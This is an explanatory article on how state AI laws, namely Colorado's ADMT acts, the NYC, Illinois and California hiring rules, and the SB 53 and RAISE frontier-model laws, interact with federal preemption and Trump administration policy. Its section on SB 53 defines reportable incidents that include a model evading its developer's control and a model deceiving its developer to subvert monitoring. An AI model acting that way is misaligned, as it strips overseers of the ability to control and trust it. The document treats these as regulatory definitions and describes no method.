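# Conflicts between state AI laws and US federal policy: frontier-model safety and algorithmic discrimination

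## How state AI laws and federal policy can conflict

The states and the federal government can both regulate artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2025 they have disagreed about which of them should. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, counted more than 149 key laws on AI and its risks that at least 40 states, under both Republican and Democratic governments, had enacted since 2019. The administration of President Donald Trump considers many such laws a burden on the industry and has tried to stop or displace them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (November 29, 2026) traced the main federal attempts of the past year to a presidential order, a White House proposal for legislation and a draft statement by an agency. None of these is a statute, and Congress has so far passed no law to stop or displace the state laws.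 This matters because a federal statute can displace a state law, while a president's statement of policy generally cannot.

### Two kinds of state law

Three of the disputed laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, apply to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The laws require the most of large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Broadly, these companies must publish a safety plan and report serious incidents to the state.

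Legislators had catastrophic harm in mind. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state, European and voluntary rules, found that all the state bills it examined cover cyberattacks, serious crimes with minimal human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Most also cover loss of control over the AI itself. The current bills set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

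Other state laws govern the use of software to make consequential decisions about people, which are decisions that seriously affect a person's access to work, credit, housing, education, health care, insurance or similar goods. These laws address unfair refusals, which harm individual applicants or tenants. The software need not be powerful. Colorado's current statute covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) defines as technology that processes personal data and computes outputs such as predictions, rankings or scores. Laws of this kind can bind both the developer that builds a system and the deployer that uses it to make decisions.

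The original Colorado AI Act of 2024 never took effect, so older commentary on Colorado's law may be out of date. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, weeks before the original was due to start on June 30. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). It drops the concept of "algorithmic discrimination", the original Act's term for unlawful differential treatment or impact caused by an AI system, and relies on notice and disclosure. Much of the federal criticism of Colorado targeted the repealed text.

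Suppose a lab in California trains a frontier model. A vendor in Texas sells a hiring tool that uses the model to rank job applicants, and an employer in Denver uses the tool to decide whom to interview. The frontier laws concern the lab, whether or not anyone uses its model for hiring. Colorado's law concerns the vendor and the employer, even if the tool runs on a model too small to count as frontier. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the replacement law also voids contract clauses that purport to indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts with such technology, so the employer cannot use its contract with the vendor to make the vendor pay for the employer's own discrimination.

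Discrimination has two legal meanings. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as race or sex, as the Denver tool would if it marked applicants down for being women. Disparate impact is using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. If the tool marked down everyone with a two-year gap in employment, and so screened out far more women than men, the employer would have to justify the rule as a fair test of fitness for the job.

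The original Colorado Act covered both disparate treatment and disparate impact. In the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump objected that the Act might force a model to give false answers to avoid "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. The objection makes most sense for disparate impact, since a vendor could even out results across groups by changing scores that the model had calculated accurately.

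### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so valid federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, sorts the Supreme Court's preemption cases by how Congress shows its intent to displace state law.

Preemption is express when a federal text declares it. In the Airline Deregulation Act, for example, Congress forbade the states to regulate airlines' prices, routes and services. Preemption is implied when it follows from the structure and purpose of the federal law, and it takes two forms. Under field preemption, federal law covers a subject so fully that states cannot add even rules that agree with it. Arizona, for instance, could not make it a state crime to break the federal rule on carrying alien registration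 papers. Under conflict preemption, a federal rule displaces a state rule that conflicts with it. The Supreme Court's example is a federal ban on avocados with more than 7% oil, which would displace a state ban on avocados with less than 8%, because no avocado could satisfy both.

Field preemption is the broadest of these and the hardest to infer. The Court has refused to infer it from the detail of a federal scheme alone. It has also applied a presumption against preemption in areas that states have traditionally governed, though Adkins and colleagues show that it has done so inconsistently. Congress has enacted no comprehensive scheme for AI, so a company would currently have little basis for arguing that federal law occupies the field.

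When Congress legislates, it must choose between a floor, which lets states require more, and a ceiling, which does not. New York's RAISE Act, for example, gives labs 72 hours to report incidents. If Congress set a ten-day deadline, New York's shorter one would remain in force under a floor but be preempted under a ceiling. Federal law on the release of hazardous substances is a floor, since it lets states impose additional requirements. In November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called for "floor preemption" of state AI laws, which would preserve more protective state laws and preempt weaker ones.

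A federal law can act as a ceiling on state law even when it contains a savings clause, a provision that shields some state law from preemption. Congress put such a clause in its automobile safety law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court relied partly on that clause to hold that the law did not expressly preempt a claim that Honda had negligently designed a car without a driver's airbag. But the Court then held that the federal safety rules preempted the same claim by implication. A savings clause in a federal AI bill would therefore not settle every case.

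The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* explains that federal law preempts state law by regulating private actors directly, not by issuing commands to state governments. Congress therefore cannot simply order state legislatures not to regulate AI. A preemptive AI statute would have to give labs, vendors or employers a federal duty or a federal right, such as a right to operate free of certain state rules.

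Courts can also strike down a state law that violates the Constitution, for instance its protection of free speech, even if the law conflicts with no federal statute. Another constitutional limit, the dormant Commerce Clause, bars states from discriminating against or unduly burdening interstate commerce, even where Congress has not acted. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, reads the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* as largely confining this doctrine to laws that purposefully favor in-state businesses. However, an older precedent still lets a challenger argue that a law's burden on commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

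### What an executive order can do

In *Kansas v. Garcia*, Justice Samuel Alito (2020) wrote for the Supreme Court that preemption must be based on the text of the Constitution, a federal statute or a treaty. Federal agencies' rules can also preempt state law, but only because a statute gives the agencies that power. The Education Law Center's *Executive Orders & Federal Directives* (2025) states that a federal action must have the force and effect of law to preempt state law, a test that covers Congress, agencies and the president.

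An executive order is a written directive from the president. It has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power delegated by Congress, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021). The president's discretion can weigh against a state law when a statute grants that discretion. For example, when Congress imposed sanctions on Burma, it let the president add or waive sanctions as events required. In 2000, the Supreme Court set aside a Massachusetts law restricting state purchases from companies doing business in Burma, partly because the law interfered with that flexibility.

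Congress has granted the president no comparable power over state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, instructs federal officials to sue states, list objectionable laws, attach conditions to grants and draft legislation. Bullock, who works at the legal research group LawAI, argues that the order does not preempt any state law, could not do so, and does not purport to. The signing did not change the lab's duties under SB 53. According to *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, by the law firm Baker Botts, the order could change those duties through the courts only if the Commerce Department identified the law and referred it to the Justice Department, the Justice Department sued, and a court granted an injunction.

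An order can still have large effects, because a state may repeal or soften a law to keep a federal grant or avoid a lawsuit. In that case, no judge decides whether federal law displaced the state law. Bullock considers the funding provisions the part of the order with the most potential to affect state legislation.

### Four meanings of "conflict"

People in this dispute use the word "conflict" for four different situations, and the legal consequences are far apart.

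**Impossibility** arises when a company cannot obey both state and federal law. The Supreme Court has described this as a demanding defense, and its success in drug-labeling cases has depended on what federal law allowed the manufacturer to do. Federal law required generic manufacturers to copy the brand-name label, so they could not add the stronger warnings that state law demanded, and the state claims against them failed. A brand-name manufacturer was free to strengthen its own label, so a similar claim against it survived. The Court also rejected the argument that a generic manufacturer could comply with both laws by not selling the drug. By the same reasoning, if the Texas vendor truly could not obey both laws, Colorado could not defeat the defense by arguing that the vendor could stay out of the state.

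The vendor would be in that position only if a valid federal rule forbade what Colorado requires, for example by prohibiting any adjustment to a model's scores while Colorado demanded one. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, proposed a statement that a federal regulatory scheme overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, responded that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, Broadband Breakfast reported.

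**Obstacle.** A company can obey both rules, but the state rule frustrates a federal purpose. Massachusetts lost its defense of its Burma law, even though the law had the same aims as the federal sanctions, because Congress had chosen a limited amount of economic pressure and the state had added more. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline could also be preempted if Congress enacted a longer one and meant it to be the only one, even though a lab that reported within 72 hours would satisfy both. However, Congress must have expressed the federal purpose in law. The Court has warned judges against a "freewheeling judicial inquiry" into whether a state law is in tension with federal objectives.

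**Overlap.** Two rules cover the same conduct, and complying with both costs more. The lab might have to report one incident to New York within 72 hours and to California on a timetable that varies with severity. The executive order calls this a "patchwork" and says that 50 regulatory regimes are particularly difficult for start-ups. The added cost is an argument for Congress to consider, but overlap alone does not preempt state law. In *Kansas v. Garcia*, Kansas had convicted three workers of using other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms, conduct that federal law also touches. Alito wrote that this kind of overlap "does not even begin to make a case for conflict preemption".

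The complaint about start-ups also applies much more to algorithmic-discrimination laws than to frontier-model laws. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from the heaviest frontier-model duties, but Colorado's replacement law has no exemption for small businesses that deploy the technology, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

"Conflict" can mean that federal officials disagree with a state's policy. Executive Order 14365 uses the word this way when it calls for a federal framework to forbid state laws that "conflict with the policy set forth in this order". That policy is a single sentence supporting American AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome" national framework, and it contains no rule that a company could obey or break. Justice Alito wrote that under the Supremacy Clause, federal laws outrank state laws, but the "enforcement priorities or preferences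 of federal officers" do not.

*Garcia* is an imperfect match for the AI dispute. It concerned criminal law, which has always been mainly the states' responsibility, and the federal government supported Kansas, whereas it objects to the state laws in the AI cases. But the Court based its answer on the text of the Supremacy Clause, which is the same whichever side federal officials take.

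## 2021 to 2025: state laws on automated decisions and the original Colorado AI Act

American rules on automated decisions about people began mostly with hiring. New York City passed an ordinance on hiring software in 2021, and by the end of 2025 Colorado, Illinois, California and Texas had adopted rules too, some of which reached well beyond employment. The rules differ on whether a company is responsible when its software produces unequal results that nobody intended. Colorado's original act made companies responsible for such results in more kinds of decisions than any of the others did, and Executive Order 14365 singled it out for criticism.

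### What Colorado's original act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in making one. A decision was consequential if it had a material effect on whether a Colorado resident got education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms.

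An AI system's output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome. This test was easy to meet. The Denver employer that uses a Texas vendor's tool to rank applicants would have met it even if a manager read every résumé and made the final choice, because the ranking could have changed whom the manager interviewed. The act excluded a list of everyday technologies such as calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers, but only where they were not a substantial factor in a consequential decision, so the list removed very little that the main definition had not already left out.

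Developers and deployers both owed a duty of reasonable care to protect residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A vendor that had taken reasonable care to foresee and prevent discrimination would not have breached this duty, even if its tool turned out to discriminate.

The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination protected several traits that are missing from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, including veteran status, reproductive health and limited proficiency in English. But the definition did not specify how large a difference had to be to count as an "impact", or what made an impact "unlawful". The act could be read narrowly, as applying existing civil rights standards and adding only a duty to look for violations, or more broadly, as creating new liability for, say, a tenant-screening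 tool that scored people with limited English lower. Colorado replaced the act before any enforcement case could settle which reading was correct.

Most of the text concerned paperwork. The vendor would have had to give the employer:

- a statement of the tool's foreseeable uses and known harmful uses;
- summaries of the training data, the tool's limitations and its known discrimination risks;
- an account of how the vendor had tested the tool and tried to reduce those risks;
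- whatever else the employer needed for its own assessment.

The employer would have had to run a risk-management program that was reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as the framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It would also have had to complete an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of any substantial modification. Each assessment would have had to analyze whether the tool posed a risk of algorithmic discrimination and record what the employer had done about it. Both companies would also have had to publish summaries of the high-risk systems they sold or used.

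The employer had to tell applicants about the tool before making the decision. If it rejected someone, it had to give the principal reasons, including how much the tool contributed and what data the tool used. The applicant could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

A deployer had 90 days to notify the attorney general after discovering that its system had caused algorithmic discrimination. A developer had the same time to warn the attorney general and all known deployers after its own testing, or a credible report from a deployer, revealed the problem. In effect, companies had to report evidence against themselves to the only official who could sue them under the act. The act gave individuals no right to sue, but it left their rights under other laws intact.

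In a suit by the attorney general, a company that had followed the act's requirements and the attorney general's rules was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could rebut that presumption. A company that found and cured a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review also had a defense if it otherwise followed a recognized risk framework.

The exemption for small deployers was narrow. A business with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk program, the impact assessment and the website statement, but only if it did not train the system on its own data, used it as the developer intended, and passed on the developer's impact assessment to consumers. It still had to use reasonable care and provide notices, explanations and appeals.

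Another exemption became politically sensitive. The definition of algorithmic discrimination left out systems used only to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants, if the aim was more diversity or a remedy for "historical discrimination". This exemption covered recruitment, so the Denver employer could have used AI to advertise the job to more women, but it did not cover scoring women higher once they had applied.

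The act also deferred to federal law in several places. It did not restrict anyone's ability to comply with federal law, so a company would have struggled to show that it could not obey both the act and a federal rule. It exempted systems that a federal agency such as the Food and Drug Administration had approved. It also exempted most work under contracts with the Commerce Department, the Defense Department and NASA, except on systems used for employment or housing decisions.

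### The governor's reservations and the delay

The bill passed the state Senate 28 to 7 and the House 41 to 22, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Its sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had written it alongside a matching bill in Connecticut, hoping that other states or Congress would copy them. Connecticut's governor then threatened a veto, which left Colorado on its own. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported that the Consumer Technology Association and other industry groups had urged Governor Jared Polis to reject Colorado's bill. The attorney general's office, by contrast, testified that the bill had too few guardrails.

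Polis, a Democrat who had founded internet companies, signed the act on May 17, 2024. In a signing statement quoted in Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*, he objected that anti-discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one was "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". The act's definition of discrimination did cover unintended impact, but he understated how common such rules are. Federal employment law has covered unintended effects since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The act was new in requiring companies to look for such effects in advance.

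Polis also preferred federal rules to what he called a patchwork, well before the Trump administration used the same word against the states. Within a month he, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser promised to rewrite the act. In a letter issued by the State of Colorado (2024), they proposed replacing proactive disclosure with investigation after the fact and shifting duties from small deployers to developers. They described the act as a signal to federal policymakers that states wanted a national framework.

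The rewrite took almost two years. In August 2025 Polis put the act on the agenda of a special session, which drew four competing bills and more than 150 lobbyists, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. Legislators could not agree on amendments. The bill that passed, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), changed almost nothing except the start date of the duties, which moved from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Akin Gump's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports that when Polis signed it on August 28, he was still concerned about costs to businesses and to state and local governments. The act faced a constitutional lawsuit in 2026, and in May of that year Colorado replaced it with SB 26-189, according to CBS News's *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

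### How to measure an effect

Regulators and courts usually begin by comparing pass rates. Suppose the Denver employer's tool screens 80 men and 60 women. It passes 48 of the men, or 60%, and 24 of the women, or 40%. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is

40% ÷ 60% = 0.67.

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact. To reach 0.80, the women's pass rate would have to be 48%, so the tool would have to pass 29 women, five more than it did.

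The ratio ignores sample size, so analysts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. Across both groups, 72 of 140 applicants passed, or 51%. If sex made no difference, the gap between two groups of this size would have a standard error of about 8.5 percentage points. The actual gap of 20 points is 2.3 times that, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. With a quarter as many applicants, 12 of 20 men and 6 of 15 women would pass. The ratio would still be 0.67, but chance would produce a gap that large about 24% of the time. In a large sample, the ratio can be acceptable even when chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap, as when 60% of 5,000 men and 50% of 5,000 women pass, a ratio of 0.83. The guidelines allow for both situations and treat four-fifths as a rule of thumb.

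A low ratio does not by itself make the employer liable. Under Title VII, the employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that has less disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt.

An employer can improve its ratio in two ways. It can drop a rule for all applicants if the rule screens out more women than men, as a rule against gaps in employment might. Or it can keep the rule and add points to women's scores. Title VII has prohibited the second method since 1991, when Congress barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A state law that required such adjustments would conflict with federal law. Colorado's act did not require them, because a company could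 show reasonable care by testing its criteria and removing those it could not justify.

### Four other approaches

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but does not require them to improve it. An employer may use an automated employment decision tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool produces scores instead of a pass or fail, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. The employer must post a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before it uses the tool. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.67 can keep using it under this law, although other discrimination laws still apply.

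The ordinance also covers fewer tools than Colorado's act would have. Under the city's final rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weighs a tool's ranking equally with several other factors can avoid the audit. The ordinance took effect on January 1, 2023, but *New York City set to enforce AI law* (Mobley and Flanagan, 2023) noted that the city did not issue final rules until April of that year. CIO Dive reported that enforcement would begin on July 5.

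The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, found enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Enforcement may improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission.

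Illinois House Bill 3773 amended the state's existing civil rights law, the Illinois Human Rights Act, to forbid employers to use AI that "has the effect" of subjecting workers to discrimination in hiring, promotion, discipline and other employment decisions. It also forbids them to use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. The amendments have been in force since January 1, 2026, and employers must also notify workers about the technology. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists both among the main developments for employers. Illinois requires no bias audit or annual assessment, so employers have more freedom in how they check their tools. But individuals can bring claims against them, which Colorado's act would not have allowed.

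One of California's two sets of regulations comes from the Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's employment discrimination rules. It clarifies that the existing ban on discrimination, including disparate impact, covers automated systems. The rules, in force since October 1, 2025, require employers to keep related records for four years. They also make an employer's anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim, which gives employers a reason to test even though no rule requires it. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reported in July 2026 that companies using AI to screen candidates in the state faced increasingly complex rules.

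California's privacy agency regulates automated decision-making technology through consumers' rights over their data. From January 1, 2027, businesses must give notice before using it for significant decisions, offer a way to opt out in many cases, and explain on request how they used it. The regulations apply only where software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A tool that produces a ranking falls outside them if a manager understands the ranking, weighs it against other information and has authority to reject it, although the same tool would have been high-risk under Colorado's original act.

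The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act uses an intent test instead of an effects test. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, and it states that a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. A ratio of 0.67 might prompt the Texas attorney general to ask questions, but the case would fail without other evidence, such as an instruction to prefer men. Polis had asked for something close to an intent test when he objected to regulating results. The weakness of this test is that a model can learn an unjustified pattern from old hiring data without anyone choosing it, and then no one has the intent the statute requires.

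| Law | Who is bound | Intent or effect | Main duties | Enforcer | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems in eight areas | Both, through a duty of reasonable care | Impact assessments, risk program, notices, appeals, reports | Attorney general only | Set for February 1, then June 30, 2026; replaced before it took effect |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Effect measured, with no required result | Annual bias audit, published summary, notice | City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | January 1, 2023; enforced from July 5, 2023 |
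| Illinois HB 3773 | Employers | Effect is enough | No discriminatory use, no zip-code proxies, notice | State Department of Human Rights; individuals | January 1, 2026 |
| California employment regulations | Employers and their agents | Both | No discriminatory use, four years of records | Civil Rights Department; individuals | October 1, 2025 |
| California ADMT regulations | Businesses covered by the state's privacy law | Neither; rules on process | Notice, opt-out, explanation, risk assessment | Privacy agency; attorney general | January 1, 2026; ADMT duties from January 1, 2027 |
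| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Developers and deployers | Intent required | No intentional discrimination | Attorney general only | January 1, 2026 |

### The federal turn against disparate impact

While these states were choosing their tests, the federal government began to abandon its own effects test. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. He told agencies to give such cases low priority and asked the attorney general to determine whether federal law preempts state disparate-impact rules or the Constitution forbids them. The order came eight months before Executive Order 14365 and did not concern AI in particular, but it made Illinois-style laws a potential target for the administration.

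The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, followed in September 2025 by moving to close its pending disparate-impact charges. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules that barred grant recipients from practices with a discriminatory effect but no discriminatory intent.

In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the commission had interpreted them. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026) answered on June 9 that they were not, and that the Uniform Guidelines were based on an unconstitutional reading of the statute. The Justice Department said the guidelines exposed employers to liability for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent, and so pressured them to discriminate by race.

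Suppose the earlier figures described white and Black applicants instead of men and women. An employer with a ratio of 0.67 might fear a lawsuit and quietly pass five more Black applicants because of their race. If federal guidelines had pushed it to do so, the argument goes, the government would be responsible for racial discrimination that the Constitution forbids it to practice directly.

The opinion leaves part of the doctrine in place. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, an arbitrary practice with no plausible connection to the job can still create liability under the Justice Department's reading.

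In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the opinion mischaracterizes how the standard of proof works. The steps after the ratio support them, because an employer can keep a justified test despite the gap and can drop an unjustified one without looking at anyone's race. The administration's concern still has some force in practice. Proving that a test is necessary costs money, and a cautious employer may find it cheaper to choose people by race to close the gap, although Title VII already prohibits this.

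The EEOC kept withdrawing guidance. On June 30 it rescinded two nearly 40-year-old documents, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The same article reported that former agency leaders considered the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers. In October the commission voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026). It has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

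### Why a state effects test can outlast the federal one

These steps change what federal agencies do but leave the statutes unchanged. The Justice Department's opinion does not amend Title VII or eliminate private or state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026), and it does not bind courts. An Illinois applicant can rely on the words "has the effect" in the Illinois statute before a state agency that the EEOC does not control. New York City's auditors would still calculate ratios if the federal four-fifths guideline disappeared, because the city's rules contain the formula and do not depend on the threshold.

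Title VII also expressly preserves liability under state discrimination laws, unless those laws require or permit something that Title VII prohibits. In *California Federal Savings v. Guerra* (1987), the Supreme Court relied on this approach to uphold a California law that gave pregnant workers more job protection than federal law did. Title VII therefore mainly sets a minimum that states can exceed, and weaker federal enforcement does not reduce their power to do so.

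The constitutional argument is more dangerous to the states than the preemption argument. The Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection guarantee binds them directly, so a court that accepted the Justice Department's reasoning about race could apply it to Illinois or California without finding a conflict with a federal statute. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that the Supreme Court would eventually have to confront the tension between disparate impact and equal protection, but it has not yet done so. In 2015 the Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate-impact claims, while cautioning that such claims must not lead to racial quotas.

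A ruling that states may not apply these tests to race would not necessarily end them for other traits. Courts review government classifications by sex less strictly than those by race, and they usually uphold classifications by age or disability that have any rational basis. Even if a court barred Illinois from applying its test to race, a hiring tool that screened out older applicants without good reason could still violate Illinois law.

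## 2024 to 2026: frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois ended up with nearly the same law on frontier models, whereas the states that regulated hiring software chose different tests for discrimination. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York rewrote its RAISE Act in March 2026 to match most of it. Illinois adopted a similar text in July 2026 with one large addition, an annual independent audit. The three laws rely on disclosure and hold the largest developers to the safety plans they publish, but none forbids a company to release a dangerous model.

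### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of at least $100 million. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, and would also have placed duties on auditors and operators of computing clusters, according to CSIS. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

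Newsom then convened a group of experts to propose a policy framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which took no side on any bill and based its principles on the phrase "trust but verify". For a frontier lab, this means its own account of what its model can do is accepted, but someone else is allowed to check it. CSIS notes that the report proposed independent expert testing and whistleblower protections.

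Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the disclosure requirements but dropped many of the provisions for checking compliance. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement to hire an independent evaluator, then removed it from the final text. According to a California Legislature analysis, other late amendments excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections, made assessments of internal use confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

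### Which models and companies SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its threshold of 10^26 operations only to foundation models, which learn from a broad data set, produce general output and can adapt to many different tasks. A system that only reads X-rays would not count, however much computing it used. A cluster of 25,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would take about 116 days to reach the threshold.

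The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a lab trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the model crosses the threshold. A start-up that adapts another company's frontier model with a little extra training appears to fall outside the law, because a frontier developer must itself use, or intend to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold.

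The $500 million revenue test for large frontier developers uses revenue from the preceding calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue, so it covers a small lab that belongs to a large technology company.

Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may then need further legislation. It also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt those updates. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns instead that a broad definition could burden relatively benign models.

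Outsiders also have trouble telling which developers are covered. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted only three models above the threshold in May 2026. The true number is probably higher, because SB 53 does not require developers to publish how much computing power they used.

### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

A catastrophic risk, under SB 53, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

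- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could readily find elsewhere. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

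Developers must report critical safety incidents, which the law defines more narrowly than the everyday meaning of the words suggests. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output), and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
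- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Under California's SB 53, if a model carried out a cyberattack on its own and caused $900 million in damage but no injuries, its developer would not have to report the attack unless the model had also deceived the developer. The damage would be below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, and the loss of control would not count because it injured no one. The developer also would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if no injury or catastrophe followed. California began planning stricter rules in 2026, after incidents that SB 53 did not cover.

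### What developers must publish and file

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier framework. This document must describe how the company:

- decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applies safeguards, and reviews them before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
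- protects unreleased model weights;
- responds to critical safety incidents;
- manages the risks of its own internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

It must also cover the company's use of national and international standards, its internal governance and its process for updates.

SB 53 makes a company's own safety promises binding but sets no minimum level of safety. If a lab's framework promises that outside experts will test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and the lab skips the test for one release, the attorney general can seek a penalty. Skipping the test would not violate SB 53 if the framework had never promised it. A lab that materially weakens a promise must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but no official can veto the change.

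Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers matters such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in a system card, a document many labs already publish with a new model.

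Labs may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and some risks arise in that period. California therefore requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify what they removed, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a statement made reasonably and in good faith is not a violation.

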